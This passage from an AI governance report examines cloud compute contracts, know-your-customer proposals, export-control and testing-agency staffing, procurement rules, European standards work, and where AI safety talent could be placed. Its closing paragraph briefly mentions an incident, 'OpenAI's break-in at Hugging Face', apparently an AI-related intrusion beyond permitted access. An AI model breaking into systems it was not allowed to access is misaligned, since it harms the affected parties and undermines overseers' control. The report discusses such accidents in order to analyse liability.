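SpaceX may not need the condition, because it could also cancel the deal without giving a reason. The company disclosed in its share-sale filing that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side could leave with 90 days' notice, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease followed by the same 90-day right to cancel, in posts covered by The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.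 On either account, SpaceX could eventually take the computers back, whether because Claude was dangerous or because Grok needed them.

Anthropic has since become more dependent on SpaceX. By November its agreements allowed for up to $120.5 billion of spending, IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported. The monthly bill was due to reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivered all the computing power in December, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Six months at that rate would cost $18.6 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

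The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if computing power became scarce, SpaceX could cancel and then demand two or three times the price. Musk replied that SpaceX also bore a risk, since it would earn less if computing became cheap. A provider in that position could presumably also demand better safeguards, or a delay to a model that threatened Grok. Neither is known to have happened. Outsiders would struggle to tell a safety motive from a competitive one, because a competitor can always describe a delay as a safety measure.

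If SpaceX did pull out, Anthropic's customers would bear some of the loss. Under the Bedrock terms, Anthropic can suspend their access without liability if one of its own suppliers cuts it off.

### Investors, suppliers and competitors

A cloud provider that suspends a frontier developer usually hurts its own business. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Suspending OpenAI for violating an acceptable use policy would have put both the stake and the purchases at risk. Microsoft also sells products based on OpenAI's models and develops competing models.

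The same agreement had terms that affected model releases more directly than any published policy. OpenAI could publish model weights only if the models met capability criteria, which the companies did not disclose. It also had to offer any API products it developed with other companies only on Azure. These terms gave Microsoft influence over how OpenAI distributed its models, but the exclusivity clearly served a commercial purpose, and the capability criteria may have too.

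Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft, the cloud provider in the partnership, had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first disputed the story and then confirmed it.

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by November 2024. Anthropic named AWS its main training partner and agreed to train future models on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and to help Amazon improve it. Both companies announced this as part of their deal, so the change to training can be traced to the deal, but it concerns hardware rather than safety. Anthropic also trains on chips from Google, another investor, so no single cloud provider can easily dictate terms to it.

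European customers have a legal right to switch cloud providers. Google Cloud promises to help customers with billing addresses in the European Economic Area move to another provider without switching charges, and normally allows 30 days for the migration. That would help a small developer with a few hundred chips, but it would do much less for one that needs hundreds of thousands, because another provider is unlikely to have that many available.

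Most of these contracts are secret. The US Federal Trade Commission used its legal powers to obtain documents on the Microsoft, Amazon and Google partnerships, and published a staff report in January 2025. The report found that the cloud providers had gained shares of revenue, rights to be consulted, some exclusive rights, and access to sensitive technical information. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. A cloud provider with that much access could notice a safety problem early, as Amazon did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon reported the problem even though it partly owned the developer, and its report led to government action against the company.

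### Making clouds check their customers

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that governments apply "know your customer" rules, like those for banks, to cloud providers. Providers would verify who was renting very large amounts of computing power, keep records, and alert the government to risky cases. They could do much of this from billing data, without reading a customer's files.

The US came close to adopting a version for foreign customers. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers report when a foreigner used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed such a rule in January 2024, which would also have required providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and collect details such as names, payment methods and internet addresses.

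President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The identity checks also rest on an order Trump signed in January 2021, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required cloud providers to run similar checks on any customer renting enough computing power to train one of the largest models, and to be able to shut such customers down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no such requirement. The November 2026 federal rule on data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies is narrower, but those data centres will need to know who their customers are.

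Until Commerce chose its own definition, Biden's order would have counted a model as large if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations on a sufficiently powerful cluster. A common estimate of the total is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or a thirtieth of the threshold. A cloud would not have had to report it. A lower threshold would catch more models like V3, but would also expose many more ordinary customers to checks.

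Privacy is one objection to the checks. Clouds would hold more personal data, which governments could demand and hackers could steal, and a report on a training run could reveal a company's plans. Egan and Heim rely on billing data, which partly answers the objection because the provider would not need to inspect the model. But billing data shows only how large a run is, so someone would still have to test the model to learn whether it is dangerous.

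The competition objections seem harder to answer. Foreign customers could move to providers outside the US, and small clouds would find the paperwork harder to afford than Amazon would. The largest clouds also compete with the developers they would be checking, so being able to refuse a customer on safety grounds would give them an excuse to hold back a rival. A law could reduce that danger by requiring clouds to report to a government office and letting only that office decide whether to stop a training run.

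Customer checks would be most useful for finding developers that governments don't already know about. Amazon doesn't need an identity check to know that Anthropic is training a frontier model. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so a government would learn nothing about those models from a rule about cloud customers.

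## Where do safety-minded people work, and would more of them in these institutions matter?

Safety-minded people, meaning those who choose their work mainly to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, mostly work at frontier developers, research nonprofits and government testing offices. Few of them seem to work on the six institutions. Export controls probably get the most attention of the six, and purchasing rules and cloud terms the least, though nobody publishes a breakdown. An extra person can make a difference where an institution is short of expertise, as the European standards committee and the US testing office are. Making a difference is much harder where a politician makes the decision.

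### How many people, and how much money?

In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations active in AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research, and the rest did work such as policy research and advocacy. The estimate covers more than a hundred organisations but leaves out many academics and others who do similar work elsewhere, so the true number is higher. Thousands of people, but not tens of thousands, work on misalignment (the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend), according to a looser estimate in the comments on a newsletter by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

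Neither estimate shows how many people work in each of the six institutions. But of the organisations counted in the first, only AI Standards Lab specialises in standards, and it had about two people. None seems to specialise in insurance, government purchasing or cloud providers' terms.

AI safety funding is growing faster than headcount. The figures in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, add up to about $550 million in grants in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Many figures are guesses, and the totals count some money twice. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder, with about $400 million across 226 public grants in 2025 and perhaps $1 billion in 2026.

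Funders tend to sort their grants by type of work. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited projects in technical governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis, typically for $200,000 to $2 million a year. A grant for "law" could pay for research on lawsuits, export controls or a treaty, so the categories don't show how much money goes to work on any one institution.

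Training programmes favour technical research too. Technical fellowships are expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while the 15 to 20 fellowships in governance and policy probably produce several hundred. MATS, a research fellowship, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. There seems to be no published count of policy fellows who have joined an export-control or purchasing office.

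### What a job board shows

The 80,000 Hours job board gives a rough measure of where the openings are. On 11 November 2026, the numbers beside its featured employers' names added up to 279 openings. Anthropic had 39, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 28 each, counting only jobs in safety, policy and security. Together, the three developers had about a third of the total. The US government had 15, the UK government 14, and US policy fellowships 26, some of them in biosecurity or nuclear security. The list included no insurers or standards bodies. Several employers, including the EU's AI Office, had no number beside their names, so 279 is a minimum.

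Zurek (2026) made a larger count in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysing every AI safety and security job on the same board from March 2023 to March 2026. She sorted employers mostly by name, and more than half of the postings fell outside her four groups.

| Type of employer | Postings | Largest single employer |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 645 | Anthropic, 253 |
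| Nonprofits | 440 | Not given |
| Public bodies | 386 | UK AI Security Institute, 215 |
| Universities | 229 | Not given |

Apart from the UK institute, public bodies had only 171 postings on the board over three years. That total covers CAISI, BIS, every purchasing office, the European Commission and several other governments. Even if most of those postings were for BIS, it would have had fewer than Anthropic.

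The board misses many jobs because it lists only those its staff find and consider valuable, and many senior jobs are never advertised. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* that, as a nonprofit, it may overlook good jobs in sectors it knows less well. For example, the board might never list an underwriting job that involves writing safety conditions into insurance policies.

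Only 44 postings, or 1.2%, asked for legal skills, and Zurek infers that the field probably doesn't need to attract more lawyers. But the postings only show what existing employers want. If nobody has yet set up an organisation to bring lawsuits over dangerous AI, there won't be postings for lawyers to do that work, however useful they might be.

### Who works on each institution?

The ordering below is a judgement based on known groups and job postings, and it could easily be wrong by a place or two.

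| Institution, from most to least attention | Groups linked to AI safety | Main actors from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control offices | Policy institutes such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Institute for Progress | Chip companies, national security officials, trade lawyers |
| Standards committees | SaferAI, AI Standards Lab | Companies, consumer groups, trade unions |
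| Courts | Institute for Law & AI | Child-safety lawyers, authors, music publishers, state attorneys general |
| Insurers | AIUC | Established insurers, and Verisk, which drafts their policy wording |
| Government purchasing offices | No specialist group known | Procurement lawyers, software vendors, digital rights groups |
| Cloud providers | A few researchers on computing power, such as Janet Egan and Lennart Heim | The providers' own lawyers and staff |

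Far more safety-minded people probably work on export controls than in any of the other areas. Several policy institutes have staff who work on chips, whereas AIUC is a single start-up. Its co-founder Rune Kvist was an early Anthropic employee, so the company has a fairly direct link to AI safety.

People from outside AI safety have done most of the litigation. Matthew Bergman, who represents several families suing over chatbots, founded a law centre for victims of social media and earlier represented people harmed by asbestos. Meetali Jain's organisation, Tech Justice Law, also works on technology companies more broadly. Novelists and music publishers brought the copyright cases to protect their income. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, researches and advises on legal questions rather than representing bereaved parents.

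### How many people work at BIS and CAISI?

BIS is small for an agency that decides which chips the world's largest companies may sell. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, but that the agency had no long-term staffing plan.

BIS has shrunk since then. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from spring 2026, reports that the bureau had lost 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024, which implies that about 430 remained. The unit that writes rules and handles licences had lost nearly a fifth of its 218 people. Ten of its 12 most senior jobs had changed hands since the start of 2025, and an office that worked with allies on export controls was empty.

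Most of the planned hiring is for enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested 226 positions for enforcement and 19 for specialised engineers. For the following year, Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* lists 290 more enforcement agents and 38 engineers. More agents could catch more smugglers, but BIS also needs people who can tell whether a new chip design gets around an existing export limit.

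CAISI doesn't appear to publish its headcount. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million, including a separate loan. IFP assumes a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so $15 million would pay for at most about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

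IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns it. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027. If the US spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does, CAISI would get $850 million.

CAISI has problems besides money. In June, Senator Ted Budd asked White House officials to let it resume publishing its model evaluations (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The next month, CAISI's director resigned after three months in the job (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October, according to Reuters, the White House was planning to bring three senior CAISI officials under its own science and cybersecurity directors (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). CAISI has also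 been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News reported in November that it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

### Did comments change the GSA clause?

Commenters seem to have changed GSA's purchasing clause for AI. The agency held a listening session on its June draft in July 2026 and received over 75 written comments that summer.

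At the session, Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, proposed a test for which information contractors should protect as government data. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) summarises the test's three questions: is the information tied to the government's use of the AI, does it reveal how the government operates, and can someone infer how the government operates even if no single record reveals it?

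The final clause has a new definition that sets almost the same conditions. It covers information that exists because the government used AI and that, alone or in combination, reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Suppose officials ask a model hundreds of questions about one foreign port. No single question reveals much, but together they might show that the government was planning something there.

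Will reports that the definition resembles Tillipman's suggestion. GSA said only that it was integrating stakeholder feedback, so strictly we know just that the change came after the suggestion. But the wording is close enough that coincidence seems unlikely. One person with relevant expertise probably did change a contract term for much of the federal government, though the term protects data and doesn't directly affect how a developer trains a model.

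Companies had influence too. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause passes its duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. That change could be a loss for safety, because it may exempt some developers from the duty to make reasonable efforts in training. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, but GSA did not.

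The Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other civil society groups objected to the draft's "unbiased AI principles", and GSA removed most of that language. But Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir had also complained about the rule, and Tillipman pointed out that the requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. The civil society groups may have helped without being decisive.

Will's coverage of the comments mentions no organisation focused on catastrophic AI risk, though some may have commented without attracting press attention. Any that didn't comment missed a chance to influence rules on AI training with a few days' work, since the June draft already regulated training. They should get another chance, because GSA says its formal rulemaking will include a public comment period.

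### Who shaped the chip controls?

The chip controls are probably the best example of AI safety funding helping put people near a major decision. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start CSET at Georgetown University. The next year two of its researchers, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, argued that AI software and data were poor targets for export controls and hardware was a better one. Khan and another CSET researcher, Tarun Chhabra, later joined the National Security Council. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, held a senior White House technology post from 2021 until mid-2022. BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022.

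CSET's alumni had an opportunity to influence the rule, but the government might have acted the same way without them. The first Trump administration had already restricted chip supplies to Huawei. In 2021 a national commission on AI, whose members included Matheny, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Officials justified the 2022 rule mainly by citing China's military modernisation, which concerned many people in both parties who had no interest in AI safety. CSET's researchers may have had the most influence on what the rule targeted, since they had explained in detail why AI depended on a few kinds of advanced chip.

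Their influence was also vulnerable to an election. The Trump administration declined to enforce Biden's worldwide licensing system for chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person for permission to sell more chips to China, and Trump later allowed sales of the H200.

A Bloomberg report on BIS, carried by TTNews, suggests that career staff now have little say. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, reportedly insists on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, whereas his predecessors rarely got involved in individual applications. People familiar with the matter said staff also warned him that a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies would be hard to implement. He went ahead, China responded with new limits on rare-earth magnets, and the US suspended the rule. A person familiar with the bureau's operations disputed that account, including the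 warning.

The office that sets a policy can change. The November 2026 rule on renting computing power abroad came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, so an expert who had spent years rising through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might have had no part in it.

### Do companies dominate the European committee?

JTC 21, the committee writing Europe's AI standards, is much larger than CAISI. Its May 2025 meeting brought together more than 300 experts from 24 countries, and over 1,000 more people sat on the national committees that follow its work, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*.

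The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated this work. The European Commission replied that, according to a survey the committee launched in March 2025, more than half of the experts came from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or were independent.

That doesn't really answer the complaint, because the Commission combined four groups with different interests and gave no separate figure for civil society. Some of the "independents" could be consultants with company clients, which is why the campaigners wanted consultants to name their clients. Company employees could easily be the largest single group. A headcount also doesn't show who has time to draft, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting while a small charity may be able to send someone only occasionally.

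The EU pays to reduce that gap. The consumer group ANEC gets an average of about €1.37 million a year for its standards work, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) gets €366,000. These sums cover every subject from toys to machinery, so only part of the money goes to AI. Even with this funding, the groups told EU evaluators that the cost and length of the process limited what they could do.

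Civil society has gained some positions of influence. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. ETUC leads the team that ran the survey. That team also publishes a newsletter on the committee's work for about 500 subscribers. Small Business Standards convenes the group that wrote EN 18286, the first approved standard, and the same group is drafting the standard on risk management. But Small Business Standards represents small companies, which may want lighter duties than a consumer group does.

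The drafts are confidential, so it is unclear whether any of these groups changed a requirement. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, had people at the November 2025 meeting as members of national delegations, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). That may be a better route than attending as an outside organisation, because national bodies cast the formal votes. But no clause is publicly known to be SaferAI's work.

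There is better evidence that the committee needs people. Commission officials told the November meeting that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. At the time, the drafters of the standard on datasets, which covers how to check that data are complete and representative, were asking for more contributions. But the EU slides from 2025 also list an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard as one cause of the delays. Both explanations can be right, because the committee seems to need people who understand AI and can also write testable requirements. Enthusiasts who can't write such requirements may slow it down.

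### The argument from neglect

The case for moving people into these institutions starts from diminishing returns. The first few people to work on a problem usually take the easiest opportunities, so each later arrival adds less. A common simple model makes the total benefit proportional to the logarithm of the number of people, *n*:

benefit = *k* × ln(*n*)

The next person then adds about *k*/*n*, where *k* is how much the work could achieve and *n* is the number of people already doing it. Suppose 500 people do technical safety research and 10 work on insurance. If *k* were the same for both, the next person in insurance would add 50 times as much. If *k* were only a fiftieth as large for insurance, the next person would add the same amount in either field.

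These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a low headcount isn't enough to establish whether adding safety-minded people would matter. People who agree that insurers are neglected may still disagree about *k* by a factor of 50. Insurers currently offer developers far less cover than developers could need, so even a talented underwriter may have little leverage from threatening to withhold it.

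In the model, returns also fall smoothly from the start, which may not be true of a committee. One consumer advocate among 300 experts might achieve nothing, while five who coordinate could get a clause changed. Or a single expert who volunteers to write a neglected draft could have more influence than anyone who joins later.

80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) uses a version of the argument from neglect for AI safety as a whole, which it calls "very neglected". It concedes that work in areas such as global health is much more tractable, meaning that effort there more reliably produces results, but argues that AI's urgency and importance outweigh this. That argument is less useful for choosing between jobs within AI safety. A standards expert and an alignment researcher are responding to the same urgent problem, so tractability matters much more in choosing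 between their jobs.

### Why these institutions may be hard to move

Outsiders often have no way to influence these institutions. Anyone can comment on a GSA rule, but only a cloud provider and a developer can negotiate the contract between them. An outsider could take a job at the cloud provider, but a new lawyer there would struggle to persuade the company to threaten one of its biggest customers.

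Politics is a second obstacle. In 2025, CAISI's testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within a day, so their skills mattered. By late 2026 they could no longer publish their findings, and some of them were due to report to the White House. More testers would find more flaws, but they couldn't publish the results or make officials act on them.

Useful skills also take a long time to acquire. At least nine of the senior officials who left BIS's licensing unit had worked at the bureau for a decade or more. Tillipman and Bergman were experienced specialists before they turned to AI. Government jobs may also require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. 80,000 Hours thinks transformative AI could quite plausibly arrive within five years. If it does, a student who starts a three-year US law degree now will have at most two years to practise before it arrives.

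The delay is a good reason to recruit people who already have the skills. 80,000 Hours argues that a person's fit for a type of role usually doesn't depend on which cause the role serves, which seems right for many of these jobs. A procurement lawyer could learn enough about model training to write a useful comment much faster than an AI researcher could learn procurement law. Safety-minded organisations could therefore achieve more by finding and briefing such people than by sending their own junior staff.

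Pay is another barrier, at least in government. The White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in July that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. Coefficient Giving's grants are expected to grow by about $600 million between 2025 and 2026, seven times what IFP thinks CAISI needs, but a private donor can't simply pay the salaries of government testers. IFP supports a bill to create a foundation through which philanthropists and companies could fund talent programmes for CAISI's parent agency. That would help with recruitment, but testers partly funded by AI companies would look less independent.

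### Where would an extra person help most?

An experienced tester would probably help most at a government testing office, because the work there is finding specific flaws, developers have fixed the flaws they were shown, and a staff shortage limits how many models the office can examine. Britain's institute looks like a safer choice than CAISI at the moment, because it has advertised more jobs on the 80,000 Hours board and isn't going through the same reorganisation. But it depends on developers for access, and an American secrecy rule could take some of that access away.

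JTC 21 is a reasonable choice for someone who knows both machine learning and technical drafting. Its unfinished standards on accuracy and robustness are the most likely to affect frontier models, and an extra expert would be most useful before the texts are final. The work could still have no effect if developers never have to give their customers new test results.

A chip engineer could help BIS even under leaders who ignore policy advice. The bureau needs people who can notice when a redesigned chip falls just below a limit, and it plans to hire few of them. A generalist who wants to change export policy would probably do better at a think tank or in Congress, where a change of administration is less likely to end the work.

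Lawyers worried about catastrophic risk are harder to place because they usually have no client until something goes wrong. Families and authors have already found capable lawyers because they could point to a specific injury and ask for money. A lawyer worried about catastrophic risk could still prepare by working out who would have a claim after an accident like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. If victims could recover their losses in such cases, insurers would have more reason to set safety conditions.
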